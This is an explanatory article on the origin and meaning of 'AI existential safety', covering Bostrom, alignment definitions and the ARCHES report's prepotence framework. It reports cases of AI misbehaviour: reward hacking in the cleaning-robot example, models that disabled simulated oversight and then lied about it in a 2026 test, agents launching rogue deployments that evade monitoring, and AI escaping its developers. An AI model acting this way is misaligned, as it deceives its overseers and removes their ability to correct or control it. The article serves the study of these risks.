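# "AI existential safety": where the term came from, what it covers and who adopted it

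## What "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "existential risk" meant by 2020

AI existential safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or, on broader definitions, a comparably severe catastrophe. The phrase became publicly known in 2020, when Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which lists twenty-nine directions of AI research and discusses how each might affect humanity's survival. Critch then argued that researchers needed the term alongside "AI safety" and "AI alignment". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, later used it for fellowships and for grading AI companies.

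By 2020, "existential risk", "alignment" and "safety" each already had more than one meaning, and some writers used "safety" or "alignment" to mean preventing extinction.

### Existential risk

The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He graded risks by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly each person would fare) and their probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the ones that are both global and terminal.

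The second half of that definition covers catastrophes that people survive, because the classification depends more on whether the damage is permanent than on how many people die. For example, a nuclear war could destroy industrial civilisation but leave some survivors. If no later society could regain present-day technology because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, Bostrom would class the war as an existential disaster, of a type he called a "crunch", even if humans lived on for a very long time. He put a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years among the endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

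Artificial intelligence appears twice in Bostrom's list of scenarios. One is a "bang", his word for sudden extinction, in which programmers ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The other is a "shriek", a future in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. A superintelligence with faulty goals could cause this, as could a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals to suit themselves. In that last case, humanity need not go extinct and the machine may do exactly what its owners ask, which matters for the discussion of "alignment" below.

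Bostrom recognized a problem with so broad a definition, which is that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first saying what is desirable. He noted that if "desirable" gives special weight to people alive today, even a smooth passage to a flourishing posthuman world eighty years later could count as a major existential risk, since most of those people would be dead by then. He did not resolve this. Counting extinction as an existential risk requires much less agreement about values, although Bostrom pointed out that it still assumes being alive is no worse than not existing.

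Bostrom also used "risk" broadly. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this is physically impossible, but he still counted the test as an existential risk at the time because people could not rule out the disaster with the knowledge they had. By this standard, someone can argue that AI poses an existential risk by giving a reason why nobody can yet rule out the disaster, without proving that it can happen.

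In 2013, Bostrom restated his definition of existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. In 2020, Critch and Krueger narrowed the term to extinction only.

### Alignment

"Alignment" entered AI research through a problem in economics. When one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) with different values, the principal has to find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's aims. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) studied the case where the principal is a user and the agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things. The user and the machine frame the problem differently, so the user has little basis for trusting the machine. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that trust requires in such a case and proved by construction that they can always be created.

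In a 2020 overview of AI research areas, Critch named this paper as the first to bring the concept of alignment into the field. As far as he knew, concern about extinction had not motivated the paper, and the later writers on alignment who did have that concern never cited it. If he is right, those writers probably came to the word independently.

That later literature took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. On 23 December 2014, MIRI released a technical research agenda by two of its researchers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the observation that more resources help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system would by default have reason to take resources that people are using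 and to resist anyone who tried to correct it. The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and divides the task into three questions: how engineers can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify beneficial goals formally, and how they can make sure the agent cooperates while they fix the mistakes that the first version will certainly contain.

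Soares and Fallenstein illustrated why the word "reliably" matters with an experiment in which a search algorithm was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find stranger ones, and concluded that testing alone could not justify confidence in it. Most of their agenda therefore consists of mathematical problems, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or about logical facts it has not had time to work out.

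People in the field differed over whom "beneficial" AI should benefit. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports what people in AI said when asked what they meant by "value-aligned". They typically said it meant aligned with the user's values, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell had spoken of the values of the human race. The post objects that the respondents were really describing preferences, in the economist's sense, and that a person can prefer something that isn't good. These were informal conversations, so they are weak evidence of how common each view was, but they show that the term was ambiguous among practitioners well before ARCHES.

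In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Later that year, Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition of AI alignment in the literature, but described Christiano's as a simple one that had gained some traction. Christiano at first just said "alignment", but by the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he was using the more exact label "intent alignment". His stock example of a misaligned system is one that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

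By Christiano's definition, an assistant is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. For example, an assistant might buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. It is still aligned, and teaching it more about fruit preferences would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The definition also leaves out which goals are good to have, a question Soares and Fallenstein had to include because they wanted their system to pursue *beneficial* goals.

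Other researchers also required an aligned system to succeed in doing what the user wants. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and they required the agent both to understand those intentions and to achieve them robustly. Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, was one of them. In 2020, Critch included both readings in his definition of alignment as getting an AI system to "try" or "succeed" in doing what a person or institution wants. He called the first intent alignment and the second impact alignment, and he considered nearly all the technical problems in the MIRI agenda to be impact alignment problems.

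A researcher who works on intent alignment studies a system's motives and can leave its competence to the rest of the AI industry, which has strong incentives to improve it. This approach assumes that a well-motivated system will make ordinary mistakes but rarely catastrophic ones. That is plausible, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, because a system that sincerely means to help could still build a more powerful successor that does not. Impact alignment excludes this failure because it is defined by results. But it also covers almost everything that can go wrong between an instruction and its outcome, which makes it much less useful for marking out a research topic. Both definitions consider only the person giving the instructions, so Bostrom's small group with a private superintelligence could have a machine that is aligned with them in both senses.

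People also used "AI alignment" more loosely, for the hope that AI technology as a whole will develop in ways that fit human values. Alignment in this sense is a property of a society and its technology, so inspecting a single system could not establish it. Critch thought this aim was important and deserved a name, and he suspected that the online Alignment Forum had chosen its title in this spirit. But he kept "alignment" for the narrow sense because AI researchers already tended to hear it that way. His attempt to settle the term's meaning did not end the split. In *Value Alignment*, from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Hu (2026) first went through what an AI might owe its user (following the user's intentions, preferences or interests), then pointed out that this left out everyone else and added doing what is morally right as a further reading.

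### Safety

Taken literally, "AI safety" covers any harm an AI system might cause, including a car crash. In the early 2010s, though, much of the public discussion concerned superintelligence, which many machine learning researchers found hard to connect with their own work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano, did a great deal to change this. It dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, on the ground that one can discuss accidents productively without them and that they invite imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) was blunter in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, his announcement of the paper on Google's research blog. He wrote that most earlier discussion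 had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was time to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, and the five problems are ways in which it can go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
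- It has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but can only occasionally ask people what they have lost (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learned its habits in an office and now works on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) uses the example of a robot and a vase to turn a vague worry into a research problem. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list every object that might be in the way. A more general remedy is to penalise change itself, for example through the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room and its initial state. But a robot with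 that objective would resist all change, including changes that other people make. The designer can instead compare the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future in which it does nothing. This is better, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy. Researchers can test each of these proposals in a simulator and see it fail, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

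Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to grow more important as AI took on larger roles, but readers of their paper don't have to accept any claim about extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (September 2020), Critch recommended pretending to find existential risk ridiculous and then reading the paper. He said it reads perfectly well that way, and he meant this as a point in its favour. He credited Amodei and colleagues, along with a research agenda led by Russell, with making it normal to talk about safety in computer science. He dated this change to around 2015 and 2016, though he also remembered that negative outcomes of any kind were hard to discuss before 2018.

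That is one participant's recollection, and no survey supports it, but other evidence is consistent with it. Two years after the paper appeared, Sodhani (2018) still ranked it among the most important on AI safety, although this was in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, which was already concerned with the subject. Even a later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), treats it as a commonly cited taxonomy, and uses real cases to argue that such frameworks overlook parts of how AI systems fail in practice.

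As the field became respectable, "safety" came to have two meanings. To a machine learning researcher, it could now mean preventing accidents such as a robot breaking a vase, while to many people who had been in the discussion longer, it still meant preventing a catastrophe for humanity. Critch would soon complain that the word had become a euphemism. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both meanings in one passage. It defines AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, then in the next sentence takes the field's problems from Amodei and colleagues, including the vase example.

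### "Existential safety" before 2020

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Critch worked, announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*. The phrase "existential safety" is at least a year or two older. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a post from around December 2024, Critch recalled writing a draft in 2018 under the same full title as the report. At a prospective co-author's request, he removed the draft's overview of cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of AI risk. The 2018 date fits his remark in 2020 that he had spent two years writing and thinking about ARCHES.

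This is the earliest known use, and it rests on Critch's memory of a draft. Critch also said in a forum comment that he had been pushing the short form "AI x-safety" for "~5 years or so", but the comment is undated, so it doesn't show when he started. Someone else may well have used "existential safety" earlier, since "existential risk" had been in circulation since 2002 and "existential safety" is the natural name for its opposite. ARCHES may have popularised the phrase, but there is no good evidence that it was the first to use it.

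## How the 2020 ARCHES report defined existential safety

ARCHES uses "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction. Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in that goal and wanted to start thinking about its technical side. They did not try to show that AI would probably cause extinction, or that preventing it should override other ethical aims. Most of the report consists of research directions, grouped by the number of people delegating tasks and the number of AI systems receiving them. The first three sections present the definitions and scenarios that those directions rely on.

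### Why only extinction counts

Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is more concrete and because people agree more readily that it would be bad. Discussing other catastrophes from AI takes a great deal of speculation, and people first have to settle what counts as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger expected computer scientists' discussions to be more focused if they were about survival, and thought many ways of preventing extinction would also help against smaller disasters.

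This choice excludes much of what Bostrom had called existential, including the "permanent stagnation" and "flawed realization" he described in 2013. In the first, civilisation never reaches technological maturity, and in the second it does so in a hopelessly flawed way. Bostrom's examples of a war that permanently ends industry and a small group with a private superintelligence would not count, as long as humanity survived. Critch and Krueger argued that including such futures would require a debate about what makes a future suboptimal. They also argued that these outcomes "do not naively belong" under the heading "existential", so leaving them out would confuse few readers. This second reason fits the everyday meaning of the word, but many of the researchers most interested in the subject had learned the term from Bostrom, who had included such futures since 2002.

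People disagree about whether humanity would be extinct if humans one day replaced themselves with digital copies of their own minds. Critch and Krueger left this question open because they suspected that the answer made little difference to present-day research. They also set aside new weapons that AI might help people invent, even though some of these could conceivably kill everyone.

ARCHES begins its case for worrying about extinction by comparing natural and human causes. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. If an event has not happened in any of $n$ trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance in the next trial as $1/(n+2)$, which gives about 1% for a natural extinction in the next century. ARCHES calls this calculation naive, and it covers only the natural risk. The report concludes that human activity would almost certainly be the cause of any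 extinction this century, which follows only if the human-made risk is well above 1%. On AI, it cites a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a name for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, without committing themselves to a theory of how such AI would think. They called it "prepotent", an existing English word for "very powerful", and gave it two conditions:

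- Its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

Altering the change does not count as stopping it, so people might still have some influence over what a prepotent technology does. On the web page for Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020), Critch describes the second condition more loosely, as AI that is impossible or very difficult to turn off through coordinated human effort. *ARCHES* also uses "AI system" broadly, to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate and whoever built them. Thousands of trading programs owned by rival firms could therefore count as one system.

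Bostrom had defined the more familiar term, "superintelligence", in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Critch and Krueger agreed that people could probably build such an intellect and that it could plausibly threaten humanity, but they thought an AI system could be dangerous without all of those abilities. They also thought Bostrom's arguments that nobody could stop a superintelligence assumed it would act roughly like a rational agent, and they preferred not to rely on that assumption.

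ARCHES therefore considers narrower abilities that might each be enough to make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the world's top scientists and engineers combined. An AI system with this ability could build prepotent AI, or expand its own activities as human industry has expanded at the expense of other animals. Another is replication speed. A virus can kill a large animal by using the animal's cells to copy itself, and it doesn't have to be more intelligent than its host, only able to get past the immune system. The last is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. ARCHES gives the example of the Holocaust, which one man's words did a great deal to bring about. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it is weaker evidence that persuasion could make anything unstoppable, because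 other countries eventually defeated Hitler.

AI could become prepotent before it becomes superintelligent, because prepotence requires less. CHAI, the Berkeley centre that announced the report, said prepotence was more likely to come first and called it a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" existential threat. "Inevitable" is stronger than anything in the report's own argument, which makes the danger depend on how much effort people put into safety. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. Whether a technology is unstoppable depends partly on how well humanity can defend itself, so engineers cannot tell whether a system is prepotent by examining it alone. Critch and Krueger wrote that recognising prepotence in advance would take a rigorous scientific theory.

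### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Prepotent AI is a subset of "transformative AI", a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that roughly matches the first condition for prepotence. "Unsurvivable AI" is prepotent AI whose deployment would make the Earth uninhabitable for the human species.

| Category | What its deployment would do | What people could still do |
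|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Change the Earth at least as much as humanity has | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Change the Earth that much in a way nobody could stop | Perhaps steer the change |
| Unsurvivable AI | Create conditions in which humans cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A system can move from one category to the next after its release, for example by learning new skills. If all three thresholds are crossed, they come in the order $T_{\text{trans}} \le T_{\text{prep}} \le T_{\text{MPAI}}$, where MPAI stands for "misaligned prepotent AI", the report's usual name for unsurvivable AI.

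That name gives "misaligned" an unusual meaning. Critch and Krueger described alignment in general as making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Because humanity's values are hard to define, they chose survival as the threshold for calling a prepotent system misaligned with humanity. A prepotent AI is misaligned in their sense exactly when humanity could not survive it. A system that kept people alive in misery would therefore not count as misaligned, but one that faithfully carried out an order whose side effects killed everyone would. In Christiano's sense, the second system would be aligned with the person who gave the order. Critch and Krueger recognised that people less focused on survival might want a different threshold, and suggested that they could keep the term "unsurvivable" for this one.

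*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes losing control of AI from extinction. It describes scenarios in which people can never regain control, some of which would leave humanity completely marginalised but not extinct. Under the ARCHES definitions, an AI that marginalised humanity without causing extinction could be prepotent, but it would not be misaligned, and preventing it would not be part of existential safety.

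The definitions also leave out some failures of coordination. If people could stop an AI technology by agreeing to, it is not prepotent, even if they never do agree. For example, countries might be able to halt a dangerous technology together, yet each might keep going because the others do. Critch and Krueger noticed a closely related case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction although people could prevent this at every point along the way. They said it might be a very important consideration but did not pursue it, and advised readers to take "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction" where the difference mattered.

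### The human fragility argument

To connect prepotence with extinction, Critch and Krueger used what they called the human fragility argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, food, and suitable temperatures, pressures and radiation levels. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
2. A prepotent AI would, by definition, change the whole Earth in ways that nobody could stop.
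3. Changes that are harmless at first could compound over time until one of the conditions for human life fails. Any particular failure is unlikely, but there are many possible failures.
4. An arbitrary prepotent AI would therefore most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrary planet would be.
5. So deploying a prepotent AI without any effort to make it safe would probably end in extinction. Coordinated safety work would reduce the risk, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

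The third step depends on how the possible failures are related. Suppose, for illustration, that human life requires 20 conditions and that a prepotent AI has a 5% chance of breaking each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. But developers who made an AI protect the air would probably also have made it protect the water. If the AI would break either all 20 conditions or none, the overall risk would be only 5%.

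The comparison with a planet is the weakest step. Most planets would kill an unprotected human because the processes that form planets have nothing to do with human needs. AI systems are built by people, who want to stay alive and mostly want to sell products to other people who want the same. A prepotent AI would also start on a planet that already supports human life, and it might leave many of the necessary conditions unchanged. Most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable, but that does not tell us how likely each state is, because people can deliberately produce unusual outcomes, as builders do when they arrange bricks into a house.

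A closer comparison is between humans and other animals, which cannot stop human industry. Humans are in effect prepotent relative to them and have driven many species to extinction, often without meaning to, but many others survive. This suggests prepotence does not make extinction nearly certain. However, humans need much the same air, water and temperatures as other animals, which limits how far they can change the planet without harming themselves. The comparison may be too reassuring because machines do not have these needs.

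Critch and Krueger recognised part of the problem. They wrote that the danger depends on the distribution from which the prepotent AI would come, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They said that working out how much effort would be enough was beyond the scope of their report. They mentioned Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures would be the default if AI turned the world into a tightly coupled complex system, whereas studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. But a prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely, because nobody could stop it. They asked why anyone would take that risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

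The argument therefore gives a good reason to be careful with prepotent AI, but not an estimate of the risk. Its conclusion applies to AI deployed without any safety effort, and even a careless company makes some effort to control its products.

### Five routes to deployment

Critch and Krueger then classified the ways people might come to deploy unsurvivable AI. Because they were writing for AI developers, they sorted these by what the developers knew and wanted. The classification is a series of questions, and the first one answered "yes" determines the type.

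- 1a, uncoordinated development: did no single team have primary responsibility for the technology? For instance, one group's system might lack a key ability until it learns of an open-source algorithm from another group.
- 1b, unrecognised prepotence: did the team fail to see that the technology was, or would become, prepotent?
- 1c, unrecognised misalignment: did the team know about the prepotence but wrongly believe that humanity would survive it?
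- 1d, involuntary deployment: did the team know about both dangers but lose control of the technology, perhaps through an accident or theft, or because the AI found its own way out?
- 1e, voluntary deployment: did the team go ahead anyway? The developers might not care about human survival, might hope to use the technology as a threat, or might have fallen for a morally confusing argument.

The five types cover every case, since 1e includes any case that the other four don't. The types don't show which cases are likely, and Critch and Krueger stressed that they were not making forecasts. But the types require different precautions. Better security, for example, would do little about 1b, where the developers have misjudged how powerful their system is. Their safety work then also rests on false assumptions, which makes the system more likely to be unsurvivable. In one version of 1d, a deployed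 system can become unsurvivable without changing at all, because a war between humans has weakened their ability to control or withstand it.

### Social conditions and the machine economy

A second tier of risks consists of social conditions that make these five routes more likely: unsafe development races (2a), the economic displacement of humans (2b), human enfeeblement (2c) and damage to public discussion of the risks (2d). Critch and Krueger did not claim that this list was complete.

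In a development race, each team has a reason to divert resources from safety to capability, even if it understands the danger. Hurried teams are more likely to misjudge their systems and neglect security, and a military group that is losing might deploy its system in desperation. Enfeeblement happens more slowly. If machines take over most labour, people may become physically and mentally weaker, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger proposed tracking measures such as attention span, numeracy and literacy to catch any decline early. They conceded that most research on how the internet and media affect health was observational, which made it hard to draw clear policy lessons.

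Economic displacement could lead to human extinction without any single powerful machine. People might set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. These could outcompete human firms until most trade and consumption took place between machines. Critch and Krueger wrote that many would find this future bleak, but that it would not yet threaten human survival. Autonomous corporations might then take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. Once they could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing to offer that the machines needed, and could no longer use trade to influence them.

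At that point, the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent. Its resource use or waste would by default endanger human life, according to the fragility argument. Humans might survive if the leading corporations coordinated to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection, even though people contributed nothing to the economy anymore. This is a case of 1a, uncoordinated development, because nobody would have been in charge of building the economy and so nobody would have been responsible for making it safe.

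The scenario moves quickly from losing economic leverage to losing all control. Governments have courts, police and armies, so they can shut down companies even when they have nothing to offer them in trade. Critch and Krueger assumed that autonomous corporations had replaced *all* human institutions, presumably including governments, but did not explain how that would happen. One possibility is that people would come to depend on the machine economy. If it supplied everyone's food and electricity, they might be unable to switch it off without starving, and a government might realise this only when it was too late to act without much disruption.

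Other researchers have since taken up the general idea of a gradual loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that AI systems could slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people lose control. It also cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing AI agents can act with considerable autonomy, even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. These agents can pay some of their own costs, but they are still far from running a self-sustaining economy with its own mines and factories.

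### Whether deployed AI posed an existential risk

In 2020, Critch and Krueger stated that the AI systems then in use did not pose existential risks, because their abilities and uses were too limited. They still thought that existing safety work could matter for human survival. Methods that keep self-driving cars from killing people might also work on more powerful systems, but methods that worked only on weak systems could create a false sense of security. They added that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency, which often involve no physical danger, could threaten human survival if AI gained much more influence over the world.

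At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) gave a similar but more qualified expert assessment. It considered scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which resembles the second condition for prepotence. Using evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas. In one laboratory test, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done.

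For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR also examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months. A small rogue deployment is far from prepotence, but a robust one would be harder to stop. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, and METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with them had affected some of its judgement calls.

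Anthropic's own assessments became less reassuring during the year. They concern the danger that a misaligned model inside a powerful organisation, such as an AI developer or a government, could raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in February, and still very low but higher than before in April. The rating rose to "low" in the next assessment, the company's *Risk Report* (2026), according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Anthropic is judging its own products in these assessments, and they cover catastrophic harm in general, so they are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

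In September, Anthropic also warned potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to disclose even unlikely dangers in IPO filings, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic considered this one. The article also reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, personally put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

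By November, the concern extended to models that the public could not yet use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a gap between AI's power and human control that was growing dangerously fast. Withholding a model from the public protects people only if the model stays contained. Under ARCHES's classification, an unsurvivable model that escaped despite its developers' efforts would be a case of 1d, involuntary deployment.

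## The research ARCHES placed under existential safety

Critch and Krueger were concerned with only one outcome, human extinction, but they drew on very different parts of AI research so as not to overlook anything important. They chose each of their twenty-nine directions because someone could use it to make extinction less likely. A direction did not have to belong to AI safety or ethics, and they expected researchers to pursue many of the directions for unrelated reasons. It could also have harmful side effects, because they wrote that excluding such research would have left them with a very empty document.

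This is a weak test that almost any AI research could pass. Under it, existential safety research has no subject matter of its own and differs from other AI research in its purpose and in how carefully people apply the results. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch called the list a survey, "a view rather than a plan", because a plan would have to consider which areas were neglected and which industry would solve anyway. When the interviewer then read out a line describing the report as a coarse version of a very long-term research agenda, Critch agreed that people could see it that way.

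### Delegation

Critch and Krueger organised the research around delegation, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They preferred this word to "alignment" because it still makes sense when there are several people or several systems. It is fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but less clear when a hospital uses ten. Each system could be aligned with the doctor who uses it, or the ten together could be aligned with the hospital, and it is unclear what alignment with all the doctors would mean if they disagreed. People can study how the hospital delegates its work without answering these questions first. Describing the work as delegation also makes humans the ones who act and are accountable, so nobody has to assume that an AI system has a point of view.

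There are four combinations, and the label always gives the number of humans first:

- Single/single: one person uses one AI assistant.
- Single/multi: one company runs a fleet of delivery robots.
- Multi/single: several countries jointly oversee one AI system that monitors pollution.
- Multi/multi: self-driving cars from several manufacturers carry different passengers on the same road.

Critch began using these labels in 2018, in a course he taught at Berkeley on the safety of artificial general intelligence, because his students often had different scenarios in mind without saying so. Counting stakeholders and systems takes some judgement. A company counts as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like one person, but Critch and Krueger left open when a company meets that condition. They counted AI programs as separate systems if each runs on its own physical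 or virtual hardware and can communicate with the others only through a narrow channel.

Multi/multi cases can quickly arise in ordinary business. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined OpenAI summarising thousands of customer emails for Microsoft, whose developers would use the summaries to decide what to work on next. The customers would be responsible for what they asked, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the product, but nobody would be responsible for everything that happened.

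Critch and Krueger thought successful delegation depended on three human capacities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail. A manager likewise needs to know what an employee can do, explain the task, and be able to revoke the employee's building access if he starts behaving erratically. Critch and Krueger classed unplugging a machine as control because it overrides all other instructions, though it could also be described as an instruction itself.

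These capacities are harder to define for groups. Critch wondered whether a team understands an AI system if each member does, or only if the members can also have a productive meeting about it.

### From one AI system to many

Most earlier technical work on catastrophic AI risk had focused on single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger thought this could be misleading, because a single/single situation would probably not last. According to their "multiplicity thesis", soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will have incentives to share control of it or copy its abilities.

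ARCHES describes four ways this could happen. The number of people could grow because outsiders want a share in something so powerful, or because the creators disagree about how to use it. The creators may not have discussed this in advance, especially if they doubted they would succeed. The number of systems could grow because the creators sell copies, or because rival research groups see what the system can do and build their own. Sales are probably the hardest of these to prevent, since software companies make money by running the same product for many customers.

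The thesis is about incentives, so it doesn't rule out someone blocking the copies. Some people take the thesis as a reason to make the first system powerful enough to prevent anyone from building another. Critch accepted this logic but called the plan "crazy" politically and socially. He thought it would alienate the people whose help was needed. He would also worry, if ten laboratories were all planning a safe takeover of the world, that one of them would wrongly believe it had worked out how to do it safely.

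If powerful systems do multiply, people will have to manage how they interact. Critch and Krueger considered the optimistic view that single/single research is enough for now because people can handle the rest through treaties, laws and standards. In 1987, for example, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, has governed internet protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

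On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate without technical tools prepared in advance. Trading algorithms belonging to competing firms interacted to cause the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In the First World War, military leaders had not adapted their tactics to weapons such as the machine gun. Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that in ten years, half of all people could think a thousand times faster. This might speed up science and diplomacy, but also polluting industries and attempts to seize power.

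The examples are inconclusive. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty, but people might have far less time to respond to a powerful AI technology. The flash crash and the war show that people can fail to anticipate what a technology will do, but they aren't evidence that such failures would be permanent, because share prices soon recovered and humanity survived the war.

Critch and Krueger did not say which view was right, but took the precautionary view that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the results. They wrote that the most useful pessimism leads people to prevent what it predicts. Someone who thinks the optimists are probably right can still accept this, because the effort of preparing is small compared with what is at stake. But researchers can't work out from this argument how much single/single work to give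 up, and Critch and Krueger did not rank their research directions.

### The twenty-nine directions

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Critch and Krueger were more interested in groups than these numbers suggest. They expected single/single research to help with the more complicated combinations, and comprehension to help with instruction and control. When a direction was relevant in several places, they listed it only in the earliest. Transparency, for example, appears only as direction 1, although they also wanted to use it to interpret messages between AI systems.

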